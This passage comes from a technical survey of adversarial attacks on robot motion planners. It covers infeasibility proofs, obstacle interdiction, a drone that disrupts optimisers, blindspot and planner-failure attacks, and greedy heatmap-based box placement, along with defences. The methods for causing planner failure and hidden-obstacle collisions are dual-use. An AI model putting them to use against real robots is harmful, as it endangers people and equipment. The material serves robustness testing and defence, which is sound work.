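The tests of these methods also have a weakness. To establish that their scenes were infeasible, Thomas et al. and Rath et al. ran ordinary planners for 30 minutes or more and found no path. A timeout that long makes a path unlikely but does not prove that none exists.

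### Has anyone certified a seven-joint arm?

None of these methods has proved infeasibility in the full configuration space of a seven-joint arm. Rath and colleagues' program ran out of memory with six joints, after 10 to 15 rounds of tracing. Li and Dantam ran one of their six-joint tests on a seven-joint Schunk arm with the third joint held fixed, so their proof doesn't rule out a path that moves that joint. They expected more powerful graphics processors to make proofs for seven joints possible within a reasonable time.

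Thomas and colleagues proved in under 50 seconds that a seven-joint arm had no path to its goal, by considering only its first three joints. This shortcut is sound because ignoring the rest of the arm removes possible collisions without restricting any movement. If the first three links cannot get from start to goal without hitting something, the whole arm cannot either.

The shortcut works only when the obstacles stop the links near the base. If a box obstructs only the hand, the first three links can move freely, so the reduced space contains no barrier even if the task is infeasible. Thomas and colleagues also had to choose how many joints to include, which they call a challenge. A tester could start with one joint and add others until they find a proof or the computation becomes too large.

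### Why a goal region is harder

The three methods separate one start configuration from one goal configuration. If the goal is a region, the planner can succeed by reaching any configuration in it, so a proof that no path exists must show that all of them are unreachable.

Even a single hand position can correspond to more than one goal configuration. The two-joint arm can reach most points on the table with its elbow bent either left or right, and an obstacle may block every path from the start to one of these configurations but not to the other. A seven-joint arm can usually swing its elbow while its hand stays still, so one exact hand pose corresponds to a continuous range of configurations. A goal region also allows a range of hand poses, each with its own elbow positions.

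A proof that the task is infeasible must show that the connected piece of free space around the start contains none of these configurations, so checking a sample of goals is not enough. Rath and colleagues' approach could in principle help because it traces the boundary of that piece, but they tested it only on single goals.

*Algebraic Proofs of Path Disconnectedness using Time-Dependent Barrier Functions* (2024) works directly with whole start and goal sets. It looks for a barrier function that is positive throughout the start set, zero or negative throughout the goal set, and increasing along every possible movement. If such a function exists, its value stays positive along any movement from the start set, so the movement can never reach the goal set. For closed and bounded sets under the paper's assumptions, such a function exists exactly when no path joins the two sets, and it can be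 a polynomial. A computer finds it by solving a series of optimisation problems that grow larger as the degree of the polynomial rises.

Separating a larger region can also require a larger barrier. Li and Dantam's program took 5.6 seconds to triangulate the barrier for a PackBot arm with five joints, and 0.4 seconds for a Universal Robots arm using five of its six joints. They attribute the difference to a wider goal region in the PackBot's configuration space. The PackBot's barrier also took longer to triangulate than the barrier for the Universal Robots arm using all six joints.

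### Placing obstacles as an optimisation problem

An attacker with a limited obstacle budget must decide where each obstacle will do the most harm. Mathematicians have studied this kind of problem since the 1980s, mainly on graphs. In shortest-path interdiction, an attacker removes at most k points or edges from a graph to make the shortest remaining route between two points as long as possible.

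Interdiction, which aims to cause the longest delay by removing edges, is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the graph. Lee (2016) proved in *Improved Hardness for Cut, Interdiction, and Firefighter Problems* that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within any constant factor of the best one, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, a common assumption in this field. However, a computer can quickly find the fewest edges whose removal blocks all routes between two points.

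This contrast does not carry over directly to robot arms, because a single obstacle can remove many edges at once. A box near the shoulder may invalidate thousands of edges in a roadmap, and an attacker who wants to remove only one of them will remove the others too. Lee's proof also concerns graphs in general, while a roadmap's edges depend on the geometry of the arm and the room.

Kostitsyna, Löffler and colleagues (2019), in *Most vital segment barriers*, moved the problem from graphs to floor plans. Their attacker places straight barriers in a polygon to lengthen the shortest path between two points on its outer wall. If the polygon has no holes, an algorithm finds the best position for one barrier in time proportional to the number of corners, and one end of that barrier can always be at a corner. An attacker with several barriers does best by joining them end to end into one long barrier.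 The attacker may not seal off the start or the goal itself, much as Tang and colleagues keep boxes away from the start configuration and the goal region.

Holes, such as pillars in a room, make the problem harder. It becomes NP-hard with many holes and many barriers of different lengths, but if the number of barriers is small and fixed, it can be solved in polynomial time for any number of holes. This suggests that the attacker's calculation is easier when only a few obstacles can be placed, at least against a point that moves in the plane.

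### Obstacles that may be harmless

In the problems above, the traveller knows which obstacles are real. Aksakallı and Ceyhan (2012), in *Optimal obstacle placement with disambiguations*, considered a ship crossing a minefield full of rocks and debris. The ship can see every object and has an estimate of how likely each one is to be a mine. At the edge of an object, it can accept a fixed penalty to find out whether the object is a mine, which the paper calls disambiguation. The attacker knows how the debris tends to be distributed, but not where each piece lies, and wants to make the ship's journey as long as possible.

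Aksakallı and Ceyhan ran 57,000 simulations of a ship's journey on a grid of 100 by 100 points, with 100 harmless disks and 20 to 60 real obstacles. They compared 19 layouts, with the obstacles scattered over the whole field or along straight, V-shaped or W-shaped strips. Journeys were longer when the harmless disks were evenly spaced and shorter when they were clustered. As the number of obstacles rose, journeys tended to get longer and then shorter. In one run, the ship checked 18 objects and its journey totalled 311.8 units, although a journey of 151.3 would have avoided every disk.

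In *Adversarial Obstacle Placement with Spatial Point Processes for Optimal Path Disruption* (2025), Zhou, Ceyhan and Charyyev later varied the spacing of the obstacles. Compared with uniformly random layouts, strongly regular ones raised the traversal cost by up to 40 per cent and clustered ones lowered it by up to 25 per cent. In tests with only harmless disks, the cost was highest when the centres were kept about one and a half radii apart. Neighbouring disks can still overlap at that distance, so they leave few gaps.

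Differences in obstacle placement may explain why these results seem to contradict Kostitsyna and colleagues' finding that barriers work best when joined together. Kostitsyna and colleagues' attacker calculates where the combined barrier should stand, whereas Zhou and colleagues draw the positions at random from a pattern, so a cluster may end up where it blocks nothing.

Both studies of disambiguation compare layouts by simulation and do not prove any of them optimal. They also leave a free margin around the minefield, so the attacker can delay the ship but cannot keep it from reaching its target. They are therefore more relevant to mobile robots with uncertain sensors than to an arm whose planner treats every object on its map as solid.

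### Finding which obstacles to remove

After an attack, the operator has the reverse problem of finding the fewest obstacles to remove to open a path. Roboticists call this minimum constraint removal, and Thomas and colleagues trace the robotics work on it to papers by Hauser. In a related problem, minimum constraint displacement, the goal is to open a path by moving the obstacles as little as possible.

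For a point robot in the plane, a computer can efficiently decide whether a free path exists. If there is none, finding the path that crosses the fewest obstacles is NP-hard, as *How to navigate through obstacles?* (2017) explains. *Removing Connected Obstacles in the Plane is FPT* (2020) notes that this holds even when the obstacles are line segments, though nobody knew then whether it also held for disks of equal size. The paper shows that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that the exponential part of the running time depends only on the number of obstacles to remove.

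Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2023) proved in *Revisiting the Minimum Constraint Removal Problem in Mobile Robotics* that the problem remains NP-hard when each obstacle overlaps only a limited number of others. They also found that, in the plane, a polynomial-time algorithm works if the smallest number of obstacles that must be removed is below (n + 1)/3, where n is the total number of obstacles. With 20 obstacles, this covers every scene that needs six or fewer removals.

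Rath and colleagues' list of responsible objects is a practical aid for the same task. In their two-joint example, the list contains two round obstacles, and removing either one opens a path. The operator can remove listed objects and rerun the program until the task becomes feasible, but may remove more than necessary.

### What carries over to arms

Some of these hardness results apply to robots in general. A gantry with two sliding joints among tall obstacles moves like a point in the plane, so an algorithm that found the fewest obstacles to remove for every robot would also solve the planar problem and face the same worst cases. This doesn't show that the problem is hard for a particular arm with turning joints, because the arm's forbidden regions cannot take every shape.

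The planar algorithms are less useful for robot arms. In the plane, a chain of overlapping obstacles from one wall to the other blocks every path across it, so a computer can search for the shortest such chain. For a six-joint arm, the barrier must be a five-dimensional surface, and a chain of overlapping forbidden regions may leave openings on every side.

The hard cases in the plane also involve many obstacles, whereas an attacker who places five boxes leaves the operator only 32 combinations of boxes to keep or remove. The difficulty is deciding whether a path exists for each combination. Li and Dantam note that motion planning is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

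An attacker who wants certainty has to determine, for each placement it considers, whether any path exists. At the speed of Li and Dantam's method for six joints, testing 1,000 placements would take about 16 hours, even with a single goal configuration. Practical attacks therefore optimise something faster to compute. Some use the planner's success rate, while others use greedy maximum coverage, which at each step adds the box that blocks the most configurations still free.

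## Simulations in which the attacker learns from the planner's responses

An attacker who can observe how a planner or robot responds to one obstacle placement can use the result to choose the next, without having to prove that a path is blocked. Researchers first tested this in 2020 with two simulated drones, one of which kept getting in the other's way. In 2024 a second group changed the scene around the robot instead of using a moving opponent.

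### How a nearby obstacle disturbs an optimiser

Vemprala and Kapoor attacked optimisation-based planners, which start with a complete path and adjust it to lower a penalty. They write the planner's problem as

x* = arg min over x of [ w_d J_d(x) + w_c J_c(x, a) ]

where x describes the path and a describes everything that the robot cannot control, including the positions of obstacles. The term J_d penalises undesirable paths, such as jerky ones, and J_c penalises paths that come too close to an obstacle. The weights w_d and w_c set the balance between them. Another robot in the same room is an obstacle too, so its position is part of a. Whenever it moves, it changes the function that the planner is trying to minimise.

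The optimiser changes the path in whichever direction lowers the penalty fastest, and a badly placed obstacle can leave it with no direction to follow. If an obstacle sits squarely across a straight first guess, bending the path left helps exactly as much as bending it right. The two effects cancel, and the path may keep running through the obstacle. Vemprala and Kapoor show this with a robot that moves in a plane between two points. They put a single obstacle in each cell of a grid in turn and recorded the planner's result. The planner failed at some positions, although a robot can almost always go round a single obstacle, and it needed many more iterations to succeed at others.

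The extra iterations have to do with curvature. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, describes how sharply the penalty curves in each direction. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along the main directions, and the ratio of the largest to the smallest is the condition number:

κ = λ_max / λ_min

A function with a high condition number, κ, is called ill-conditioned. Gradient descent must keep its steps short enough for the most sharply curved direction, so it progresses slowly along the flattest one. On a quadratic function with a step size of 1/λ_max, the error in the flattest direction shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/κ per step. Cutting that error to a hundredth takes about 44 steps if κ is 10, and about 4,600 if κ is 1,000. An obstacle near the path can raise κ because it adds a steep penalty towards the obstacle and very little along its surface.

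The planners in the experiments used more advanced methods (BFGS, L-BFGS and SLSQP), which estimate the curvature as they go and partly correct for it. Ill-conditioning still tends to slow them, but by less than these figures suggest.

### Choosing positions by watching the target

The ideal attacker would move to the position a that maximizes the condition number κ(a). Computing κ requires the planner's cost function, which Vemprala and Kapoor assume the attacker does not have. They replace κ with an observable quantity, the angle between the target's actual velocity and the velocity it would have without interference. Where the penalty function is nearly flat, a small push from an obstacle moves the best path a long way, so a large swerve may indicate a high condition number. This inference is loose because a robot heading straight for a wall also swerves sharply, even if its planning problem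 is easy.

To find the positions that cause the largest swerves, the attacker builds a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the angle at untried positions from the angles at a few measured ones. It also gives each prediction an uncertainty, which is larger far from the measured positions. Vemprala and Kapoor fitted theirs to trials with a randomly placed obstacle. Bayesian optimisation then picks the position with the highest expected improvement,

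EI(a) = E[ max(0, g(a) − g_best) ]

where g(a) is the uncertain angle at position a and g_best is the largest angle so far. For example, suppose that the largest swerve so far is 30 degrees. At one position the model predicts 28 degrees with a standard deviation of 2, and at another it predicts 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 20. The expected improvement is about 0.2 degrees at the first position and 4 degrees at the second. The attacker therefore tries the second, where the prediction is lower but a big swerve is more likely.

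Bayesian optimisation is usually too slow to run while both robots are moving, so Vemprala and Kapoor also devised a simpler rule:

θ_a = θ_r + 0.5 Δt (dθ_r/dt)

Here θ_r is the target's direction of flight, Δt is the time between planning cycles, and dθ_r/dt is the target's turning rate. The attacker heads for a spot in direction θ_a from the target. If the target turns left at 60 degrees per second and replans every half second, this spot is 15 degrees to the left of its current course. The target is presumably turning left to avoid something on its right, and the attacker now closes in from the left.

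The experiments used this rule in place of Bayesian optimisation. In the examples that Vemprala and Kapoor checked, the two methods gave similar positions and had similar effects on the optimiser. But the rule uses only the target's latest turn, not earlier trials, so the results below do not show how much an attacker gains by learning a model of its target.

### Crashes and extra iterations

The attacks targeted two planners for quadrotor drones, Loco and Fast. Loco used the BFGS optimiser, and Fast used either L-BFGS or SLSQP. The simulation left out the drones' exact flight dynamics. The target drone flew at constant speed from one edge of a map to the opposite side and replanned at every step. The attacker could fly no faster than the target. Each planner ran with its default weights and with a "conservative" setting that put more weight on avoiding collisions.

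In a map dense with obstacles, 100 trials of each combination gave these results:

| Planner and optimiser | Setting | Reached goal, no attacker | Reached goal, with attacker | Hit a map obstacle, with attacker | Hit the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loco, BFGS | Default | 98% | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Loco, BFGS | Conservative | 99% | 53% | 45% | 2% |
| Fast, L-BFGS | Default | 84% | 11% | 86% | 3% |
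| Fast, L-BFGS | Conservative | 100% | 52% | 46% | 2% |
| Fast, SLSQP | Default | 88% | 16% | 82% | 2% |
| Fast, SLSQP | Conservative | 100% | 44% | 48% | 8% |

Most of the crashes were into obstacles already on the target's map. When Vemprala and Kapoor let the attacker ignore its safety distance, the target reached its goal in 2 per cent of trials, and 77 per cent ended in a collision between the two robots. They consider this version undesirable because the collisions also destroy the attacker.

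In a control, the second robot flew along a random straight line, and the target reached its goal 90 per cent of the time, so the mere presence of another robot does not explain the crashes. However, a robot on a random line spends little time near the target, while the attacker stays with it throughout. A robot that shadowed the target without applying the rule would have been a better control. A separate test partly fills this gap by showing that the optimiser's iteration count stayed about equally high at the various distances the attacker kept from the target, though each average came from only 10 trials.

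In a second map with few obstacles, crashes were rare, but with either setting the optimisers needed more iterations on average when the attacker was present. For one sample trial, Vemprala and Kapoor took the highest iteration count seen without an attacker as the limit. With the attacker present, Loco exceeded this limit in 40 per cent of its replanning steps and Fast in 30 per cent, so a robot with a hard deadline would have had no finished plan at those steps.

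The theory explains these delays better than the crashes. Loco's condition number occasionally rose very high during attacks, which would slow the optimiser down, but a high condition number does not by itself make an optimiser settle on a colliding path. Vemprala and Kapoor attribute the crashes to local minima, which are colliding paths that no small adjustment improves. An extra obstacle can easily create a local minimum in a crowded map.

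In most of the crashes, the planner probably missed a free path. Vemprala and Kapoor did not check whether one remained when each crash occurred, but the attacker blocked only one place at a time in a map that the target normally crossed. With a final collision check on each path, the planner would have reported a failure in many of these cases, and a drone can respond to that by braking.

As a defence, Vemprala and Kapoor suggest planners that do not refine a path step by step, such as those that choose from a library of ready-made movements. They add that tuning can make a particular planner more resistant, though the planner then usually needs more iterations. The conservative setting raised the success rate under attack from 10–16 per cent to 44–53 per cent.

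These results apply only partly to robot arms. A box on a workbench cannot follow an arm and respond to each new plan. But it enters the penalty function of an optimiser such as CHOMP in the same way as the drone, and the grid test suggests that a single stationary obstacle can make such a planner fail. A basic RRT has no penalty function for an obstacle to make ill-conditioned, so an attacker has to defeat it by other means.

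### Running the planner inside the search

*Characterizing Physical Adversarial Attacks on Robot Motion Planners* (Wu, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2024) describes a "planner failure" attack, which alters the robot's physical surroundings so that the planner finds no solution. Wu and colleagues call this attack and a second one, described below, the first on motion planners through the physical environment, although Vemprala and Kapoor's drone had also worked by getting physically in the way. According to the summary published by Civic and Responsible AI, subtle changes to the scene made the planner fail 95 per cent of the time. The test problems came from an existing tool for benchmarking planners.

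Tang and colleagues describe the method as a loop that repeatedly queries the target planner to improve the placement of obstacles. In general, such a search repeats four steps:

1. Propose a change to the scene that stays within the attacker's limits.
2. Run the planner on the changed scene, several times if its samples are random.
3. Score the change, for example by the share of runs that failed.
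4. Use the best-scoring changes to propose new ones.

The attacker doesn't need to know how the planner works, but the loop needs many runs. If the planner's true success rate in a scene is 50 per cent, ten runs will usually give a figure between 30 and 70 per cent, so the search can easily pick the worse of two placements. The runs also take longer as the attack improves, because a sampling-based planner uses its whole time limit when it fails. With a five-second limit, ten failed runs take 50 seconds. When Tang and colleagues reran the method to compare it with their own, it took about 20 minutes per task.

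A search that counts only failures can also be slow to start. If the planner succeeds in every trial with the first hundred placements, they all get the same score, and the attacker cannot tell which way to move the boxes. Planning time is a more informative score because it can rise well before the first failure.

The 95 per cent failure rate could mean that the attack has made 95 per cent of the tasks infeasible and left the rest untouched, or that every task is still feasible but the planner finds a path in only 5 per cent of its attempts. An operator could tell which by trying each task ten times. In the first case, 95 per cent of the tasks would still fail. In the second, about 40 per cent would succeed at least once if the attempts were independent, and more would succeed with longer time limits.

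According to Tang and colleagues, the tasks Wu and colleagues used also required the hand to reach a specific pose within tight tolerances, which makes them easier to obstruct than tasks with a goal region.

A tester who wants to find only missed paths could record one valid path before the search starts and compute its swept volume, the space that the arm passes through. If the search may not place obstacles in that space, the recorded path stays free in every scene. The attacker then cannot seal off the goal, so every failure is a missed path and points to a weakness in the planner.

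Developers can also use this kind of loop to look for programming errors. *Search-Based Test Generation for Robotic Motion Planning Algorithms*, by Baughan, Hatch and colleagues, presents a tool that automatically checks whether a planner is implemented correctly, using gradient-free optimisation over obstacle configurations. When the obstacles block every path to the goal, the planner is right to report failure, so that result must not count as an error.

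The attacker's score can also include how noticeable a change is. Alharthi and Brandao (2024), in *Physical and Digital Adversarial Attacks on Grasp Quality Networks*, attacked neural networks that rate possible grasps. In one version, the attacker places or attaches a new object in the workspace. Their evolutionary search minimises both how noticeable the attack is and how likely the robot's chosen grasp is to succeed. A search for planning failures could also minimise noticeability, which would favour a slightly shifted parcel over a box in mid-air.

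### Obstacles that the sensors miss

Wu and colleagues' second attack, the "blindspot" attack, aims for a collision instead. It exploits the limited field of view of the robot's sensors and the areas hidden behind other objects. In the benchmark problems, it led to collisions 90 per cent of the time.

An object can hide a space wider than itself from a camera. If a box 10 centimetres wide stands one metre from the camera, the hidden strip half a metre farther back is 15 centimetres wide. An attacker could hide a second box there. The second box has to stand where the arm is likely to pass, so the attacker needs to predict the path. This is easy if the planner is an optimiser that always starts from the same first guess. An RRT returns a different path each time, so the attacker does best with a hidden spot that many of these paths cross, such as the space just in front of the goal.

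Blindspot attacks do not change the planning success rate, so testing for them requires running each path in a simulation that contains the hidden objects, or on a real robot with soft obstacles.

The obvious defence is to treat all space the sensors cannot see as occupied. The arm then stays out of hidden areas and cannot hit anything in them, as long as nothing moves. But this makes planner-failure attacks easier. An attacker could put a thin panel close to the camera, and the planner would treat everything behind it as solid and might report failure even though that space is empty. A second camera, at another angle or on the arm's wrist, reduces the hidden space without this drawback.

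### Switching planners as a defence

An operator whose planner fails might try another one. Whether this works depends on how well an attack computed for one planner transfers to another, which Wu and colleagues analysed for their attacks. In Tang and colleagues' rerun, the search queried RRT and placed five boxes, which lowered RRT's success rate to about half in each of three scenes. Switching to PRM* would have raised the rate by 22 percentage points in one scene and by about 5 or less in the other two. BKPIECE, which is tree-based like RRT, did no better than RRT in any of the scenes.

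An attack may transfer well between planners because the boxes block every path, in which case no planner can solve the task and the operator has to move a box. High transfer can also occur when a path remains. RRT, PRM* and BKPIECE all rely on random samples, so a passage too narrow for one of them is likely to give the others trouble. An operator who switches between these three may see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the task is infeasible. A planner that concentrates its samples near obstacles, or an optimiser that starts from a good first guess, would be a more useful second choice.

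When an attack transfers poorly, a second planner finds a path in the same scene, which shows that the first planner missed one. Switching planners then works better than retrying. If the attack has cut one planner's success rate to 5 per cent but left another's at 60 per cent, ten attempts with the first have a 40 per cent chance of finding a path, compared with 60 per cent for a single attempt with the second. An operator with a spare processor can run both at once and use whichever path is found first.

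An attacker who expects the operator to have a second planner can query both during the search and score each placement by the higher of the planners' success rates. This takes roughly twice as many runs, and each placement must work against both planners. A second planner therefore gives the operator some benefit even if the attacker knows about it, unless the attacker has enough boxes to block every path.

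Attacks that depend on one planner's peculiarities may also stop working when an object moves slightly. Sadeghi and colleagues attacked two driving planners in simulation by searching for small errors in what the car perceives. They found that inputs close to a successful attack generally did not cause a failure. Perception errors are different from boxes on a workbench, but the finding suggests a simple check, which is to move each box by a few millimetres and run the planner again. If the planner now succeeds, the attack probably relied on a peculiarity of that planner or on a gap of almost exactly the arm's width. If it still fails, the boxes are more likely to block the way by more than a few millimetres.

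Switching planners does little against blindspot attacks because the new planner works from the same incomplete map. It avoids the hidden box only if its path happens to go elsewhere.

### Using the search to repair a scene

The same kind of search can find changes that make a failing task succeed. Liu and Brandao (2024) do this in *Generating Environment-based Explanations of Motion Planner Failure* to help people understand why a planner failed. Their programs identify the objects responsible and show how to move them so that the task becomes feasible, which resembles minimum constraint displacement. Martim Brandão also worked on Wu and colleagues' attacks.

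Liu and Brandao propose two methods. The first is evolutionary optimisation, which tests a set of candidate scenes and makes new candidates by varying the best ones. It does not need access to the planner's internals, so it suits sampling-based planners. It also works with optimisation-based planners when speed does not matter, for example when an engineer is investigating a failure.

The second method optimises the path and the positions of the objects together. In Vemprala and Kapoor's notation, a simple problem of this type is

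min over x and a of [ w_d J_d(x) + w_c J_c(x, a) + w_m ‖a − a₀‖² ]

where a₀ is the current layout of the objects and the last term penalises moving them far from it. If the path runs through a box, the optimiser can bend the path, shift the box or do a little of both. It solves one problem in which path and scene change together, while the evolutionary method has to plan again for every new scene.

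Liu and Brandao report that joint optimisation is 4,000 times faster than the evolutionary method, with a slightly lower success rate. At that ratio, it would finish an hour-long search in less than a second. They recommend it for interactive use. If an attempt fails, the program can fall back on the slower method.

Attackers cannot use this speed-up directly. A repair changes the path and the objects together to lower the same penalty, and it finishes once one path is free. In an attack, the objects have to raise the penalty while the planner lowers it, and blocking one path is not enough because the planner can look for another. A single joint optimisation does not represent these opposing aims, so an attacker still has to find out how the planner responds to each placement or estimate the response.

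A successful repair comes with a path, which proves that the new scene is feasible but not that the old one was infeasible. Suppose an RRT misses a narrow gap between two boxes, and the program suggests moving one of them two centimetres to the left. The RRT will then find the wider gap, so the suggestion is useful. But an operator would be wrong to conclude that the box had been blocking the way, since a longer search might have found a path without moving anything.

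Engineers use similar searches to design workplaces for robots. *Optimizing the Design of Robot Environments via Interleaved Optimization and White-Box Motion-Planning* runs motion planners inside a gradient-free search for better surroundings, where planning takes up most of the running time. To reduce this time, it modifies the planner so that the outer search can limit the planner's work. For instance, if a new layout matters only when it beats the best one so far, the planner could stop as soon as it is clear that the layout will not. An attacker with white-box access could similarly save time by stopping each run once the planner has found a path.

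A repair can also change the robot instead of the scene. Wu and Brandao (2025), in *Robot Arms Too Short?*, compute the smallest change to a robot's design that would let it complete a failed task. This change helps explain the failure, for example by showing that certain links are too short. In their user study, people who received these explanations understood the cause of the failure, and how to recover from it, better than people who received other kinds.

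## Experiments in which the attacker never queries the planner

An attacker can work out where the arm is likely to be without running the planner. Tang and colleagues use only this information in their attack. They map the places the arm tends to occupy, then put boxes in the ones it occupies most often between the start and the goal.

### Mapping where the arm tends to be

The program divides the space around the robot into voxels, small cubes that are the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels. It then builds up a score for each voxel in three steps:

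1. Draw random configurations, discarding any in which the arm hits something, until 15,000 valid ones remain.
2. Give each configuration q a weight w(q) based on its manipulability and its clearance, so that agile postures with room to spare count for more.
3. Find all the voxels that the arm fills in that configuration, and add the weight to each of them.

Tang and colleagues call the result a kinematic occupancy heatmap. If R(q) is the space that the arm fills at configuration q, the heat of a voxel v is

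H(v) = Σᵢ w(qᵢ) · 1[v ∈ R(qᵢ)]

where the sum runs over the 15,000 configurations, and the last factor is 1 if the arm fills the voxel and 0 if it does not. If every weight were 1, dividing H(v) by 15,000 would give the share of valid configurations in which the arm fills that voxel.

Tang and colleagues describe the heatmap as a density of feasible trajectories, but the samples are separate configurations with no movement between them. A voxel can therefore be hot because of configurations the arm would never pass through on its way to the cup.

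The 15,000 samples cover the seven-dimensional configuration space sparsely, since a regular grid of that size would have only about four values per joint. They are still enough for a usable heatmap because the arm fills many voxels in each configuration. If the arm fills a voxel in 1 per cent of its valid configurations, about 150 samples will contribute to that voxel's heat, with a random error of roughly 8 per cent. But a narrow passage in configuration space may contain no samples, in which case the heatmap will not reflect it.

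If the samples are spread evenly over the joint angles, the weights also help correct the uneven density of hand positions. Dupoiron, Michaud and Roberge (2026), in *HERON*, describe this problem in one of the first maps of this kind. Hand positions from random configurations cluster near a singularity because large changes in joint angle move the hand only slightly there. For the two-joint arm with half-metre links, hand positions are about six times as dense when the elbow is 10 degrees from straight as when it is at a right angle. A weight proportional to manipulability would cancel this difference in density.

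However, the weights also bias the boxes toward the arm postures with the highest manipulability and clearance. A basic RRT doesn't account for either property, so an attacker who wants to stop it must also block routes through postures where both are low.

### Earlier maps of a robot's surroundings

Roboticists have long scored the space around an arm for purposes other than attack. *RichMap* (2026) traces the practice from manipulability, which rates a single posture, to capability maps, which rate every voxel. A typical capability map records the share of hand orientations the arm can achieve in each voxel. Such a map can help a mobile robot decide where to park before it starts work. Tang and colleagues' heatmap instead counts every part of the arm. An attacker needs this information because a box can stop the arm by blocking its elbow, even where the hand never goes.

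The dynamic roadmap, a version of PRM for rooms with moving obstacles, is a closer forerunner. According to *Serialized Red-Green-Gray* (2026), Leven and Hutchinson introduced the method, which divides the room into a grid and lists, for each cell, the points and edges of the roadmap at which the arm would occupy part of that cell. When a camera detects an object in a cell, the planner deletes everything on that cell's list and searches what is left. An attacker can use the same lists to find the cells where an obstacle would remove the most points and edges.

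### Placing the boxes

The heatmap describes the arm in general. The task comes in when the program chooses candidate positions for the boxes, which must lie in the corridor between start and goal and keep the required distances from both. The program then looks for a set S of at most M boxes that covers as much heat as possible:

F(S) = Σ H(v), summed over all voxels v inside at least one box in S

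Each voxel counts only once, even if two boxes cover it. Computer scientists call this a maximum coverage problem.

Trying every combination would take far too long. A corridor 60 centimetres long with a radius of 30 centimetres has about 21,000 candidate positions on a 2-centimetre grid, and these allow about 3 × 10¹⁹ sets of five boxes. The program therefore places the boxes greedily, one at a time. At each step it picks the position b that adds the most heat to the boxes already placed:

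gain(b) = F(S ∪ {b}) − F(S)

On this grid, that takes about 100,000 evaluations for five boxes.

Suppose that there are three candidate positions and the attacker has two boxes:

| Position | Heat of the voxels it covers | Total | Gain after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4 and 3 | 12 | – |
| B | The same 4 and 3, plus a new 3 | 10 | 3 |
| C | A separate 6 | 6 | 6 |

The program picks A first because it has the highest total. Position B has the next highest, but 7 of its 10 units lie in voxels that A already covers. The program picks C second because A and C together cover 18 units, while A and B would cover only 15.

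A position's gain never increases as other boxes are added, so a program can skip many of the calculations. If an out-of-date gain is too low for the position to be chosen, the current gain must be too low as well. *CAGE* (2026) attributes this shortcut, called lazy evaluation, to Minoux.

Counting each voxel only once can still count a configuration twice, because two boxes in different places may both block it, one by obstructing the upper arm and the other by obstructing the hand. Take ten sampled configurations with equal weights and three boxes that each cover one voxel. The arm fills the first voxel in configurations 1 to 6, the second in configurations 1 to 5 and the third in configurations 7 to 10, so their heats are 6, 5 and 4. The greedy rule picks the first two boxes, which cover 11 units of heat but block only six configurations. The first and third boxes cover 10 units and block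 all ten.

A dynamic roadmap avoids this error because its table records which configurations each voxel blocks, so a program can count each configuration blocked by a set of boxes only once. *Superfast Configuration-Space Convex Set Computation on GPUs for Online Motion Planning* (2025) describes such a table, which links each voxel to the IDs of the roadmap points that would be in collision if that voxel were occupied. The heatmap keeps only the sum for each voxel, which takes less memory but doesn't record which configurations are blocked.

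### What the greedy rule guarantees

Greedy coverage with M boxes is guaranteed to cover at least 1 − (1 − 1/M)^M of the heat that the best M boxes could cover. This is 70 per cent for three boxes and 67 per cent for five, and it never falls below 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent. *GIST* (Fahrbach, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) credits the result to Nemhauser and colleagues (1978) and cites Feige's proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fraction higher than 1 − 1/e in general unless P = NP.

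The proof is short. Let B be the heat that the best M boxes cover.

1. At any step, adding all M of the best boxes to the ones already placed would bring the total to at least B. Together they would therefore add at least the gap that remains, B − F(S).
2. At least one of them would add 1/M of that gap or more.
3. The greedy rule picks the box that adds the most, so its choice adds at least as much.
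4. Each step therefore cuts the gap by a factor of at least 1 − 1/M, and after M steps the gap is no more than (1 − 1/M)^M times B.

Tang and colleagues formulate the attack as budgeted maximum coverage, in which some items may use more of the budget than others. Their boxes are all the same size, so the budget simply limits the number of boxes, and the proof applies to that case. An attacker using boxes of different sizes under a limit on total volume would need a more complex algorithm for the same guarantee.

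The guarantee applies to heat, and an attacker can cover most of the heat without making the planner fail. Suppose an arm can reach the cup through a wide opening that holds 90 units of heat or through a tight gap that holds 10. Boxes that cover the whole opening collect 90 per cent of the heat, but the task remains feasible because the arm can still use the gap. The attacker has to close every route to make the task infeasible, and the last one may hold hardly any heat. Conversely, a small post near a shoulder joint with limited rotation can cut the configuration space in two, regardless of how much heat it covers.

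The requirement that box centres be at least 5 centimetres apart invalidates the guarantee even for heat. Step 3 of the proof assumes that the greedy rule can still choose any of the best boxes, but some of them may be too close to a box already in place.

For example, suppose that the attacker has two boxes and only three useful positions, in a row and 4 centimetres apart. The middle position collects 10 units of heat and the outer positions 9 each. The outer two are 8 centimetres apart, which is beyond the 5-centimetre limit, so the attacker may use both and collect 18 units. The greedy rule takes the middle position first, which rules out both of its neighbours. It collects 10 of the 18 possible units, or 56 per cent, whereas the guarantee for two boxes would have been 75 per cent. A finer grid can reduce the loss, because it may include a position just over 5 centimetres from the middle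 one that collects some of the remaining heat.

Fahrbach and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for this same greedy rule with a minimum distance, as part of a method for choosing varied training data. The rule achieves at least half the value of the best selection whose items are all more than twice the minimum distance apart. For Tang and colleagues' boxes, that selection is the best layout with all centres more than 10 centimetres apart.

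*A Note on Submodular Maximization over Independence Systems* (Kuhnle, 2019) gives a bound for any constraint under which some choices exclude others. If a permitted set holds at most M items, the greedy rule achieves at least 1/M of the best value, because it starts with the best single item and no set of M items has more than M times that item's value. With five boxes, this guarantees only a fifth of the best possible heat.

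These are worst cases, and the loss in Tang and colleagues' scenes may be small. The rule can even help the attack by keeping the boxes from crowding into the hottest spot. But the evidence that the attack works has to come from experiments.

### Success rates in simulation

Tang and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated seven-joint Franka arm in three tabletop scenes. They generated the scenes with MotionBenchMaker (Chamzas, Quintero-Peña et al., 2021), a tool that produces test problems for common robots in realistic surroundings such as shelves and kitchens. Different groups can use the same problems instead of making up their own, a common practice that Chamzas and colleagues consider prone to bias.

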